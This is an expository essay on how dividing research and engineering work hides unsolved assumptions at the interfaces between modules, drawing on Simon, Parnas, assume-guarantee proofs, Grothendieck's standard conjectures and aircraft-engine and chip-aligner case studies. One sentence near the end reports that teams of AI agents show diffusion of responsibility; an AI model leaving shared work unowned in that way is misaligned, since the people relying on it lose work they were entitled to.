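# How modular research programmes hide their hardest assumptions at the interfaces between modules

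## What are the modules of a research programme, and what passes between them?

A research programme is a body of related investigations aimed at one large result, such as a vaccine, a particle accelerator or a proof. Programmes of any size divide the work. Baldwin and Clark (2006), in *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, give three purposes for dividing a design: to make complexity manageable, to let people work in parallel, and to leave room for future uncertainty. Problems can appear late, when somebody has to join the parts. One team may have finished its share assuming that another would supply something, when the other team never agreed to supply it or does not know how.

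Suppose a town wants to warn households before its river floods, and gives the job to two teams. The first team forecasts the height of the water at the bridge six hours ahead. The town requires an error below ten centimetres on at least 98 days in 100, and in a trial year the forecast misses that target on only four days, three of them flood days. The second team builds a telephone alarm that uses the forecast to work out which streets will flood and calls every house in them. The team tests the alarm on the recorded heights of past floods, and every house gets its call in time. Both teams have done what the town asked. But when the river floods in the first autumn after they connect the two systems, the forecast is half a metre too low and the alarm calls no one.

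Each team's share of the work is a *module*, a part of a problem or system that one person or team works on separately. The *interface* is everything one module must be able to take for granted about another, whether or not anybody has written it down. In the town, the written part was a format (one height per hour, in centimetres), and both teams kept to it. The unwritten part was the claim that the forecast is accurate on the days when the river floods. This is an *interface assumption*, a claim that one module relies on and another has to make true, although it may turn out that no module is responsible for doing so.

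A *contract* states what a module needs from the others and what it delivers if it gets that. Writing one would have exposed the gap. The alarm team would have promised to call every threatened house if it was given a height correct to ten centimetres during floods, and the forecasters had promised nothing about floods in particular. *Composition* means joining modules and arguing that the whole has some property because the parts do. The town argued that a good forecast and a good alarm make a good warning, but it used "good" in two senses. *Integration* is the stage at which people join separately made modules and run them together, which here happened only just before a real flood. An *end-to-end test* covers the whole chain from first input to final result, in this case from rain gauge to ringing telephone. Running one on data from a past flood would have revealed the fault in an afternoon.

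Suppose the teams find the gap in time and add a requirement to the plan that the forecast be accurate during floods. If nobody knows how to forecast this river in flood, the plan contains a *relocation*, a division that leaves the original difficulty intact inside an interface assumption or another module. The alarm may be useful one day, but the hard part of the town's problem was always forecasting the river on those three days a year, and the plan merely assumes that this can be done. A backup forecast helps less than it seems to if both forecasts rely on the same rain gauge and the gauge clogs in heavy storms. That would be a *common-cause failure*, in which several safeguards or pieces of evidence fail at once for one shared reason.

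### Strong links inside, weak links between

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) makes the best-known argument for modular construction, using a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Their watches have about 1,000 parts each, and customers often interrupt them by telephone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds subassemblies of about ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so he loses only the subassembly he is working on when the telephone rings.

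Simon calculated the difference. Let p be the probability of an interruption while a watchmaker adds any one part. Tempus completes a watch with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Hora completes a subassembly with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, though he needs 111 of them per watch. If p is 0.01, Tempus succeeds about 44 times in a million attempts and Hora about nine times in ten. Simon concluded that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long. That is roughly double the true figure, because his shortcut counts about five parts for each of Hora's attempts, when most attempts run to the full ten. The expected number of parts a watchmaker must add to get n in a row without interruption is ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1)/p. For a whole watch, this comes to about 2.3 million parts for Tempus and about 1,170 for Hora over his 111 subassemblies, a ratio near 2,000.

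Simon's essay turns to research when it discusses problem solving, where partial results that represent recognisable progress play the role of stable subassemblies. His example is a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Opening it by blind search would take fifty billion billion trials on average. If the safe is defective, so that each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 trials are enough. The click helps because it shows that a dial is right whatever the settings of the other nine, so nobody has to touch that dial again. If each click depended on the unknown positions of the other dials, all ten dials could click and the safe could still be locked.

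Simon called systems that allow this kind of piecemeal work *nearly decomposable*. Interactions within their parts are strong, and interactions between the parts are weak but not negligible. He described a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between its rooms, and flimsy partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after several hours the cubicles within any one room have almost the same temperature, while the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is nearly uniform. The matrix of heat-flow rates between cubicles has large entries in square blocks along the diagonal, one block for each room, and entries no bigger than some small number ε everywhere else.

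With a matrix of that shape, each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room describes the building as well as one per cubicle. A team assigned to one room could therefore ignore the neighbouring rooms for a morning, but not for a week. Simon granted that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but argued that such systems are common in nature. He made an exception for the economy, where consumption has strong links to most of the other subsystems.

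How strongly two modules are linked depends on the system itself, and drawing a boundary between them does not weaken the link. The town made the forecast and the alarm separate modules. The two tasks need different skills and look separate on paper, but during a flood the alarm's success depends almost wholly on the error in the forecast, so the town had divided the system at its strongest link.

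### Connections as assumptions

David Parnas saw a similar failure while on leave at the Dutch firm Philips in 1969. *The Secret History of Information Hiding* (Parnas, 2002) describes a lunch at which Jan, who was writing a compiler, asked Johan, the database expert, what opening a file involved. Johan drew the layout of a control block on a napkin, marking where each address and control bit went, and Jan's colleagues copied the drawing and filed the copies. Later the layout had to change, but Johan forgot about the napkin and the compiler team kept using the old layout. When the firm integrated the two products months later, they did not work properly. Finding the cause took some time, and correcting the compiler took longer. Parnas had tried to stop Johan from making the drawing, but he concedes that Jan was right that the compiler group needed some information, and at the time Parnas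 could not say what the two groups should have exchanged instead.

Parnas stated the general principle in a 1971 paper, *Information distribution aspects of design methodology*, which the blogger Adrian Colyer summarised under the same title in 2016. Parnas defined the connections between modules as the assumptions that modules make about each other. He called the common view, that the connections are transfers of control, passed parameters and shared data, a "highly dangerous oversimplification". On his definition, a team may change its own module only in ways that leave the other modules' assumptions true, and a data format is only the visible part of an interface. Lecture slides from the Software Quality Research Laboratory at the University of Limerick (2003) give the example of mailing-list software whose main data structure holds only addresses with a five-digit postal code. The programmers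 who chose that structure assumed, knowingly or not, that every customer the firm would ever have would have such an address.

Other software researchers took up the definition. Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995), in *Architectural Mismatch*, traced the difficulty of building systems from existing parts to the assumptions built into those parts. A textbook section also titled *Architectural Mismatch* sorts such assumptions into those about what a component provides and those about what it requires, which are the two halves of a contract. The section acknowledges that nobody can list them all, but cites the software for the A-7E aircraft, whose designers specified about 120 small modules and wrote down roughly a dozen assumptions for each. People on the project felt that this had effectively removed integration as a separate stage. There was no comparison project to test that impression,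 but the A-7E work does show that a partial list is practical on a large project.

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, used a small indexing program to explain how a designer should draw the boundaries between modules. The program takes lines of text and produces every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, so that "rivers rise fast" also yields "rise fast rivers" and "fast rivers rise". It then prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. The conventional division follows the flowchart, with one module to read the input, one to make the shifts, one to sort them, one to print them, and a fifth to control the sequence. Parnas's alternative hides a design decision inside each module. For example, only the line-storage module depends on how the text is stored in memory, and the other modules call it to get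 a given character of a given word. He called this criterion *information hiding*, and tested it by asking which modules a programmer would have to alter if a decision changed.

| Decision that changes | Division by processing step | Division by hidden decision |
|---|---|---|
| Input format | One module | One module |
| Keeping all lines in memory | Every module | Line storage only |
| Packing four characters to a machine word | Every module | Line storage only |
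| Storing the shifts as an index | Shifting, sorting and printing | Shifting only |
| Sorting the whole list once, in advance | Sorting and printing | Sorting only |

Both divisions work, and Parnas noted that the finished programs could be identical once assembled. He treats a module as an assignment of responsibility, so the two designs differ in what each team has to know. Teams using the first design must agree on the table formats before they can work separately, while teams using the second can start much earlier because they need to agree on little more than the names of some functions and the types of their parameters.

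He also tried the method on a class. Five groups of students each took one module of a project, and the four members of each group each wrote their own version of it, which made 1,024 possible programs. The class tested 25 of them, chosen at random, and all eventually ran. Because the students did not know which versions would be combined, they could not rely on anything outside the written interface. Yet Parnas reports that he missed an assumption in the indexing program itself, which only one person had noticed in the thirty years since publication. Every module was written on the assumption that the data were strings of strings, which ruled out a much faster method of sorting by whole numbers unless several modules changed together.

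The word "hiding" can mislead here. Parnas wanted to hide choices that other teams don't need to know, and to state explicitly what those teams may rely on instead. Commenting on Colyer's summary, he complained that developers had adopted the secrecy without taking the time to write that statement. In a relocation, a claim that the other teams do need goes missing.

### When the modules are open questions

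The modules of a research programme are unsolved questions, so an interface assumption may prove false of anything that anybody could build. Nobody doubted that a programmer could write Parnas's indexing program, which he reckoned would take a good one a week or two. A product team with a bad interface usually just has to rewrite code. Each of Parnas's modules hides which of several workable methods the programmer chose, and other teams can safely ignore that choice. A research module may hide the fact that no method works, and no choice of interface will protect the other teams from that.

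His test of changeability also applies to research if we consider findings instead of design changes. For each module, researchers can ask how many others would have to start again if its findings were unfavourable. For example, a proof that this river is unpredictable in flood would leave the town's alarm team with no forecast to connect its alarm to.

The interfaces between research modules are often prose. One paper might describe a method that works given a reliable measurement of some quantity, while another reports a measurement that is reliable in a different sense. A reader can combine the two without noticing the mismatch. Mismatched software often fails to compile or run, although *Architectural Mismatch* treats the case in which it runs and produces a wrong answer as more insidious. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (2013) distinguishes two kinds of modularity in programs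 that reason from if-then rules. Syntactic modularity is, roughly, the freedom to add or remove one rule without editing the rest. Semantic modularity requires a rule to keep its meaning whatever the other rules are. Semantic modularity is a reasonable assumption when the reasoning is certain, but it rarely holds when the reasoning is uncertain. In the scheme that the medical program MYCIN used for weighing evidence, it required a strong assumption of conditional independence. Most research findings are uncertain, so the same caution applies to using a finding from one paper in somebody else's argument.

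The boundaries between modules are also harder to draw in research than in product design. Product designers can set rules that everyone working on a separate module must follow if the modules are to fit together. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* calls these design rules, and setting them requires someone who understands the whole. When a problem is unsolved, knowing which parts depend only weakly on each other may be a good part of the solution. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, observed that writers who recommended modularity had paid little attention to what makes a division appropriate.

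Integration may also be years away, or never happen. Jan and Johan learned of their mistake within months because Philips wanted one working product, but a scientific paper can count as finished even if nobody ever joins it to another. It is still legitimate to work from an assumption that nobody can yet satisfy, because a conditional result has value and tells other people what to look for. But it is a mistake to count that result as a fixed share of the whole job, as one could with each dial that clicks on Simon's safe.

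Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) divide their problems in the same way. An *alignment agenda* is a research programme meant to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. One common module is *scalable oversight*, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided, such as checking a program too long for anyone to read. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is a composition argument in the sense above, because its conclusion about the whole system rests on separate claims about the system's parts, its tests and the conditions of its use.

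## When does dividing a problem make it easier?

Suppose a device has ten switches, each either up or down, and works in only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Someone trying them one at a time may have to try all 1,024. Now suppose five switches control the left half of the device, the other five control the right half, and each half has a lamp that lights when its own switches are set correctly. Two people can then search the halves separately, trying at most 2⁵ = 32 combinations each, or 64 in total.

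Few problems split so cleanly. Suppose k of the ten switches affect both halves and the rest are divided evenly between the two people. For each of the 2^k settings of the shared switches, each person has to try every setting of their own (10 − k)/2 private switches, so together they make 2^k × 2 × 2^((10 − k)/2) tries.

| Shared switches (k) | Private switches per half | Settings to try | Saving over 1,024 |
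|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 64 | 16-fold |
| 2 | 4 | 128 | 8-fold |
| 4 | 3 | 256 | 4-fold |
| 6 | 2 | 512 | 2-fold |
| 8 | 1 | 1,024 | None |

Every row assumes ten switches and two searchers, so the gain depends only on how many switches they share. With eight shared switches, each person has one private switch. For each setting of the shared switches, they try two settings each, which makes four in total, the same number as without dividing the search. In general, if each half has p private switches, dividing the search shortens it by a factor of 2^(p − 1). Six shared switches in a ten-switch device leave two private switches per half, so dividing the search only halves it. In a 100-switch device, the same six would leave 47 private switches per half, and dividing the search would shorten it by a factor of about 70 trillion.

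The calculation also depends on the lamps, which, like the clicks on Simon's safe, show when one part is right. Without them, the pair would have to try all 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations together. It also depends on both people knowing which switches they share. Suppose there are two shared switches, and each person, working on a separate copy of the device, takes them for private ones and stops at the first setting that lights the lamp. If every position of the shared switches is equally likely, the two answers agree about them only one time in four. The other three times, the device does not work even though both lamps have lit.

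### Promises that depend on each other

Computer scientists who prove programs correct have worked out when guarantees about separate parts combine into a guarantee about the whole. Their method, *assume-guarantee reasoning*, applies to systems whose parts run at the same time. Each part has a contract that guarantees how it will behave if its environment, which includes the other parts, meets certain assumptions. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, trace this form of contract to a 1983 paper by Cliff Jones. The first rule they know of for circular contracts, in which the parts rely on each other's guarantees, comes from a 1981 paper by Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy.

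Write A for what a module assumes and G for what it guarantees. With two modules, the tempting argument runs as follows:

- If A₁ holds, then G₁ holds.
- If A₂ holds, then G₂ holds.
- If G₁ and G₂ both hold, then A₁ and A₂ both hold.
- Therefore G₁ and G₂ hold.

If module 1 assumes nothing, and G₁ alone is enough for A₂, the conclusion follows in two steps. But if each module's assumption depends on the other's guarantee, the conclusion does not follow. Suppose that all four statements are false. The three premises are still true, because a conditional statement is true whenever its condition is false. Lamport (1998) uses a counterexample of this kind in *Composition*. Two firms that each agree to build half a bridge once the other half is standing can both keep their contracts without ever building anything.

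But some circular arguments are sound, and Abadi and Lamport show the difference with two small processes. One controls a number c and repeatedly sets it equal to d. The other controls d and repeatedly sets it equal to c. Both numbers start at 0. Suppose the first process guarantees that c is always 0 if d is always 0, and the second guarantees that d is always 0 if c is always 0. When the processes run together, both numbers do stay at 0. Suppose instead that the first guarantees that c will eventually equal 1 if d eventually does, and the second guarantees that d will eventually equal 1 if c eventually does. Each process satisfies its new guarantee individually, but when they run together both numbers still stay at 0 forever.

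The "always" promises work by induction over time. Abadi and Lamport require each module's guarantee to hold up to step n + 1 if its assumption has held up to step n. Both guarantees therefore hold at the first step, whatever the other module does. If both guarantees hold up to step n, they make both assumptions true up to step n, so both guarantees hold up to step n + 1, and so on for every later step.

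This argument works only for promises that, if broken, are first broken at a definite moment. Verifiers call these *safety properties*. A promise that c will "eventually" equal 1 has no such moment, since even after a million steps c might still become 1. A research team's promise to supply a reliable method one day has the same form, and two teams can wait on each other for years without either breaking its promise. A deadline provides such a moment. If the first process has to guarantee that c will equal 1 by step five, assuming that d will too, the one-step rule requires it to set c to 1 before it can check whether d has become 1. A process that only copies d cannot do this, so checking that process alone reveals the circularity.

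Dividing a proof into parts may be valid and still save no work. Abadi and Lamport conclude that decomposition simplifies a proof only if each part works under a simple assumption about its surroundings. Their example of a useful division is a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b. One process subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and the other subtracts a from b whenever b is larger, until the two are equal. In a more realistic version, the first process copies b into its own memory before subtracting, so it could subtract an out-of-date value if b changed in between. Whoever checks this process must therefore assume that b does not change while a is larger. The assumption holds because the other process changes b only when b is larger, and the checker does not need to know anything else about that process's code.

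Lamport came to doubt that dividing a proof often makes it easier. He subtitled his 1998 paper "A Way to Make Proofs Harder", and argued that splitting a proof along the boundaries between processes rearranges the same steps and adds the work of inventing and checking assumptions. He allowed an exception for parts small enough that a computer can examine all their possible behaviours. *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008) describes a test of that exception on every way of dividing each test system in two, using two automatic checkers and machine-generated assumptions. The divided check could handle a larger system than a check of the whole in only a few cases, and then the system was only a few sizes larger. In *You assume, we guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) found the method more useful, but also found that success depended critically on constructing suitable "abstraction modules",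 simplified stand-ins for parts of the system. Finding a good place to cut and a short description of what lies on the other side is itself skilled work.

### Four conditions for a real division

The switches and the circular contracts suggest four conditions that a division should meet if it is to make a problem easier:

1. The guarantees of the modules together imply the goal.
2. Each team can check its own guarantee, given its assumptions, without waiting for the other modules.
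3. Each module is easier than the whole problem.
4. Some module, or something people already have, makes every assumption true, and any circle of assumptions has a step-by-step argument like the one above to support it.

Each condition catches a failure that the others miss. If one person sets five of the ten switches and another sets four, both can finish an easy job that assumes nothing, but the device does not work because nobody set the tenth. That plan fails because its guarantees do not imply the goal. Removing the lamps makes local checking impossible. A plan whose modules are "find the right combination" and "write it down" fails only the condition on ease. The town in the flood example failed the condition on supply because nobody had undertaken to provide the forecast that its alarm needed.

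The condition that each module be easier than the original problem is the hardest to apply. One can count the settings of switches, but nobody knows how hard an open problem is until somebody solves it. Still, suppose that every module but one is routine, and so is joining them. Then solving the remaining module all but solves the original problem, so that module cannot be much easier. The plan has concentrated the difficulty in one module without reducing it. Knowing this can be useful as a reason to put the best people on that module, but it does not justify reporting that most of the modules are done.

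This reasoning assumes that difficulty is a fixed quantity, like the number of settings in a search. But how hard a problem is for researchers also depends on the methods they have, and restating the problem may let them use a method that did not obviously apply before.

### Less clever agents

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used a version of the condition on ease to defend a way of explaining the mind. A theory that explains sight by a little man in the head who watches a screen explains nothing, because it leaves unexplained how the little man sees. In *Brainstorms* (1978), in a passage he later quoted in Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008), Dennett proposed replacing the little man with a committee. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English begins with a flow chart of evaluators, rememberers and overseers. The programmer then breaks each of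 these *homunculi*, or little men, into smaller ones and, "more important, into less clever homunculi". Those at the lowest level only add and subtract, which a machine can do, so the explanation no longer relies on any intelligence that it has not explained.

Dividing a problem can move the difficulty into one module without reducing it. This commonly happens when one module needs the same ability as the whole system, under a different name. For example, a plan for a translation program might have one module that looks up words, one that parses sentences, and one that chooses the wording that best preserves the meaning. The third module is itself a translator, and the plan doesn't include a method for building one.

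As a general test of divisions, though, Dennett's condition is too weak. It applies to each agent separately, so a collection of adders and subtractors satisfies it even if nobody knows how to connect them into something that understands English. The difficulty is then in the flow chart, which specifies how the agents are composed. The division must also end in agents simple enough for a machine, but agents could become slightly less clever at every level without ever becoming that simple. Gessell and De Brigard (2018), in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, argue that Dennett's later views are in tension with the idea of an unintelligent lowest level that one can explain mechanically.

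The test also rejects good plans. Explaining intelligence by intelligence is circular, but a builder can use whatever already exists. The flooded town could buy its forecast from a national weather service whose models are far more complicated than the entire warning system, and the division would be sound if the forecast were accurate in floods.

In mathematics, a part can be stronger than the whole and still be easier to prove. For example, suppose we want to prove that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square. Direct induction fails because knowing only that the sum so far is some square m² doesn't guarantee that the next sum, m² + 2n + 1, is also a square. But induction does prove the stronger claim that the sum is exactly n², because n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². A rule that every part must be weaker than the whole would exclude this proof.

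### The last of the Weil conjectures

In the 1960s Alexander Grothendieck pursued a plan of this bolder sort to prove the Weil conjectures, a central problem in modern geometry. André Weil had made these conjectures in 1949 about the number of solutions that polynomial equations have in finite number systems. In arithmetic modulo 5, for example, the equation y² = x³ + x + 1 has eight solutions, and geometers count one more "at infinity", which makes nine. A simple estimate for a curve in a system of q numbers is q + 1, which is 6 here. For curves of this type, the count can differ from that estimate by at most 2√q, which is about 4.5 here, and the actual difference is 3.

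Weil's last conjecture extends this bound to smooth shapes of any dimension. The *Frobenius map* raises every coordinate of a point to the power q, and the solutions are the points it does not move. Geometers can count them by studying how the map acts on a series of spaces, called the *cohomology* of the shape. The action on each space has scaling factors, or eigenvalues, and the conjecture states that every eigenvalue on the i-th space has absolute value q^(i/2). By the mid-1960s, Bernard Dwork, Grothendieck and others had proved Weil's other conjectures, but not this one.

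Grothendieck planned to derive it from the *standard conjectures*, which *Incidence equivalence, a survey* (2026) dates to around 1964. They concern *algebraic cycles*, which are formal sums of the smaller shapes that polynomial equations define inside a larger one. The Lefschetz-type conjecture is that a certain basic operation on cohomology comes from an algebraic cycle. The Hodge-type conjecture is that a certain product of cycles is positive, as the square of a length is. Roughly, the two together would supply a notion of length that the Frobenius map preserves after suitable rescaling. The eigenvalues of a transformation that preserves lengths all have absolute value 1, and undoing the rescaling changes that absolute value to q^(i/2).

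That proof would have been short and natural, but it would have relied on two unproved conjectures. *Motive Theory Hidden in Karaji-Pascal Triangle* (2026) quotes Grothendieck as writing that these conjectures would lead "considerably further than Weil's conjectures" and that proving them, along with solving one other problem, was the most urgent task in algebraic geometry.

Pierre Deligne, Grothendieck's former student, proved the last Weil conjecture in a 1974 paper without using the standard conjectures. He first obtained a weaker bound, which let an eigenvalue exceed its predicted size by a factor of up to √q. He then applied that bound to the product of m copies of the shape. The m-th power of the eigenvalue appears there, and it too can exceed its predicted size by a factor of at most √q. The original eigenvalue can therefore exceed its predicted size by a factor of at most q^(1/(2m)),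 which approaches 1 as m grows. A symmetry of the eigenvalues gives the matching lower bound.

The standard conjectures remain open in general as of late 2026. Over the complex numbers, the Hodge-type conjecture is a theorem, and *The Lefschetz standard conjectures for 4d-dimensional Kummer-type hyper-Kaehler varieties* (2025) notes that the Lefschetz-type conjecture would imply all the others. The July 2026 survey still lists the Lefschetz-type conjecture as unknown. In September, *Cartan Determinants in algebraic geometry* (2026) assumed a version of the Hodge-type conjecture in one of its theorems.

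Mathematicians have settled more for abelian varieties, the higher-dimensional relatives of the cubic curve above. In August *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds over finite fields* (2026) proved the one standard conjecture still unproved for those of dimension four. In October OpenAI released a proposed proof, written by one of its models, of the Hodge conjecture, a related problem, for abelian varieties with a large amount of extra symmetry. If the argument holds, it and earlier results of James Milne together imply the Hodge-type standard conjecture for all abelian varieties, as Xie (2026) explains in *What the Machine Invented*. On 24 November Sun (2026) set out a proof of another related conjecture over finite fields in *The Tate Conjecture in Positive Characteristic*. According to Sun, the construction that would give the standard conjectures in characteristic zero, the setting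 that includes the complex numbers, is still an open problem.

Of the four conditions, Grothendieck's plan did well on logic, because the standard conjectures imply the last Weil conjecture and anyone could check that deduction without proving them. It failed on supply and, with hindsight, on ease, since the standard conjectures remain unproved more than fifty years after the last Weil conjecture was proved. As a way to prove that conjecture, the plan relocated the difficulty without reducing it.

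### When a hard reduction is still progress

Grothendieck's effort was still worthwhile, because the standard conjectures gave mathematicians a precise account of what a theory of *motives*, a common source for the different kinds of cohomology, should look like. The conjectures predicted, for example, that motives of a certain kind break up completely into simple pieces. Steven Kleiman, who heard Grothendieck lecture on the subject, recalled him calling this a "miracle", and Uwe Jannsen later proved it without assuming the standard conjectures. A reduction to unproved conjectures can also yield results in particular cases, because the conclusion holds in any case where someone proves the assumptions it depends on.

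Sometimes the harder problem is the better one to work on. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet proved that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from a conjecture linking elliptic curves to modular forms, a class of highly symmetric functions. The conjecture covered far more than Fermat's equation, and many specialists thought it out of reach. But it belonged to an active field with powerful methods, while direct attempts to prove Fermat's theorem had failed for three centuries. Andrew Wiles began work on the conjecture when he heard of Ribet's result, and by 1994, with help from Richard Taylor, he had proved enough of it to prove the theorem.

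Ribet and Grothendieck each reduced a famous problem to a stronger statement that nobody could prove at the time. A checklist applied in 1965 or 1986 would have marked both statements as unproved, but it could not have predicted that one would be proved within a decade and the other would not. A reduction therefore deserves credit for the new methods and partial results it makes possible, but the unproved statement should stay on the list of open problems. Mathematicians did keep the standard conjectures on that list, so nobody thought the last Weil conjecture was settled before Deligne proved it.

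## Why do unsolved assumptions go unnoticed between teams?

Anyone who read Grothendieck's plan could see which conjectures it depended on, because mathematicians state the premises of a deduction. Teams on a divided project seldom have a list of their assumptions. Engineers working on one module may not realise what they are assuming about another, and the people who could tell them may belong to a different group. Most of the direct evidence on how this happens comes from companies that make complicated products, where researchers can compare the connections between parts with the contacts between the people who design them.

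Melvin Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, argued that organisations produce designs that copy their own patterns of communication, an idea Fred Brooks later called *Conway's law*. Two components will rarely work together unless their designers have talked and agreed on an interface. Once a manager has divided the staff into groups, the groups can't effectively pursue any design that needs a conversation nobody has arranged, so the manager has already made some of the design decisions, perhaps without knowing it.

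If two groups never talk, they will not design a connection between their parts, but one part may still heat or shake the other.

### An aircraft engine with 569 interfaces

Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles (2004), in *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development*, looked for such gaps in the development of the PW4098, a large Pratt & Whitney airliner engine. The engine had 54 components in eight systems, and each component had its own team. Experts on the design listed every case in which one component depended on another to work properly, 569 in all. The researchers then asked each team which other teams it had gone to for technical information during detailed design. They called an interface "unmatched" if the team that depended on a component had not gone directly to the team designing it.

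The experts also rated each interface from −2 (harmful) to +2 (required) on five kinds of dependency: spatial, structural, material, energy and information. The researchers added up the ratings, ignoring the signs, and called an interface strong if the total was above 4.

| Interface | Number | Unmatched | Share unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 319 | 150 | 47% |
| Strong | 250 | 70 | 28% |
| All | 569 | 220 | 39% |

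Where the two teams belonged to different groups, 52% of the interfaces were unmatched. The researchers considered this better than one should expect, because both interfaces and conversations were concentrated within groups. They had predicted that strong interfaces would get more attention than weak ones even across group boundaries, but their statistical tests did not support this. Engineers told them that people had mistaken many strong cross-boundary interfaces for weak ones and so had not planned for them.

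The 39% overstates how many of the listed interfaces nobody looked after. Teams in the same group often got their information through a third team, and the comparison left out six integration teams that talked to almost everyone. But the experts' list was incomplete. The survey found 74 exchanges between teams whose components had no listed interface, and some of these concerned critical connections the experts had missed.

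Structural and thermal dependencies between groups were especially easy to miss. Teams in the same group tended to hear from colleagues when a load or temperature changed, but teams in different groups had fewer chances to find out.

### Simplified neighbours and shared words

A team working alone has to test its part against something, usually a simplified version of the parts around it. The philosopher William Wimsatt described this as a general bias of reductionist research, which explains a system by studying its parts. The LessWrong post *Reductionist research strategies and their biases* summarises the biases he listed in a 1980 paper, including the tendency to simplify the environment before the system. For example, a biologist might try to model an animal's daily rhythms without modelling the daily cycle of light and dark.

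Wimsatt's main case was the dispute over group selection, the idea that natural selection can favour some groups of organisms over others. Many mathematical models had suggested that the effect was negligible, but they commonly assumed that migrants from all the groups mixed in one pool before founding new groups. This mixing removes much of the difference between groups that group selection depends on, so by simplifying how groups form, the modellers had assumed a good part of their conclusion.

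The habit is reasonable, because nobody can model everything and the part is what the researcher wants to understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* reports Wimsatt's objection that researchers who use only reductionist strategies systematically overlook relevant features, which is not an argument against studying parts. In a divided project, each team describes its own module in detail and replaces the neighbouring modules with something simple. When two teams do this to each other, neither model contains the connection between them. The town's alarm team did this by testing on recorded water levels, which amounted to assuming a perfect forecast.

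At Pratt & Whitney, teams relied on a list of component requirements as a simplified description of their neighbours' work. Managers had the teams update it regularly, partly to encourage contact between groups. But Sosa and colleagues describe two cases in which teams kept to the listed requirements and saw no need to meet the neighbouring team. A meeting would have revealed loads passing between the components that were not on the list. Nobody checked those loads, and they caused problems later. By contrast, one team working on the low-pressure turbine realised that a test of the fan would send high loads through the whole engine, and arranged to meet a fan team.

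Two teams can also agree on a statement but understand it differently. The PW4098 was a new version of an existing engine, so the shapes at many interfaces were supposed to stay the same, but the forces and heat passing through some of them changed. One team could correctly call such an interface "unchanged", meaning its dimensions, while the neighbouring team thought "unchanged" included the forces and heat. Robyn Lutz found that misunderstood interfaces were a leading source of safety-related software errors on two NASA spacecraft.

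### When an old assumption stops being true

Some assumptions go unnoticed because they have been true for years. In the 1970s, carmakers began using a stronger steel that allowed thinner, lighter body panels. One company's engineers used their usual methods to design a hood from it, and in tests the hood vibrated with the engine. They found that those methods had always worked with ordinary steel, though "no one knew quite why". The engineers had been relying on some property of the old steel without knowing it.

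Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, use this case to distinguish component knowledge, which is about the parts, from architectural knowledge, which is about how they fit together. Early in an industry's history, firms experiment with both. Once most of them have settled on one arrangement, they compete by improving the components, and their knowledge of the arrangement becomes habit. This knowledge persists in who meets whom, which information engineers ignore, and where they look first when something goes wrong. These habits save effort while the arrangement stays the same. If the arrangement changes but the components do not, the firm may think it already understands the new product.

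Their main evidence comes from the makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that shine light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer to make computer chips. In early "contact" aligners the mask touched the wafer, which could damage the mask or contaminate the wafer. A "proximity" aligner holds the mask slightly above the wafer. Both kinds have a mechanism for setting the gap between mask and wafer. In a contact aligner the mechanism's accuracy hardly matters, because mask and wafer are pressed together when the light comes on. In a proximity aligner it has to hold the mask at the right height and exactly parallel to the wafer, and its accuracy depends as much on the rest of the machine as on its own design.

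Kasper Instruments had about half the market for contact aligners in 1973, when it added a proximity mode by slightly modifying its existing gap mechanism. Customers complained that the results were inaccurate. Kasper blamed the customers' wafer processing, because it believed processing errors had caused most of the trouble with its contact aligners. When Canon brought out a proximity aligner with a redesigned gap mechanism, a team at Kasper examined it and pronounced it "merely a copy" of Kasper's own. The team had judged it by the criteria for contact aligners, in which the gap mechanism was not important. Kasper lost sales until it left the industry in 1981.

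Henderson and Clark counted four such changes of arrangement in the industry, and each time the leading firm lost its position. They relied heavily on interviews, many held years after the events, so hindsight may have made the pattern look neater than it was. Kasper also had other troubles, including an inaccurate automatic alignment system and frequent changes of senior management. Still, its experts had both the complaints and a rival's machine to examine, so a lack of information cannot explain why they missed the problem.

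### Finished parts and unowned connections

Another aligner company, GCA, eventually recognised that its rival Nikon had a better machine, but could not work out why. GCA had organised its engineers by component, and Nikon's main improvements were in how the optical system fitted with the rest of the machine. According to Henderson and Clark, few engineers at GCA were responsible for understanding such interactions. Each department could do its own work well without anyone finding out why Nikon's machine was better. Researchers have observed a similar diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents. After the engine study, Pratt & Whitney assigned some of its neglected connections to particular people. For example, a new team took charge of the loads that a broken fan blade would send through the engine.

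Managers can more easily give credit for finishing a component than for preventing a problem between two components. Once an industry has settled on how components fit together, the market also rewards work on components, since a better component immediately helps to sell the product. GCA's engineers pushed their component technology to its limits while the company was losing its lead. None of these studies measured how much credit engineers received for each kind of work, so the role of credit is an inference from what the firms did. Credit probably matters at least as much in research, where a person can build a career on papers about one module.

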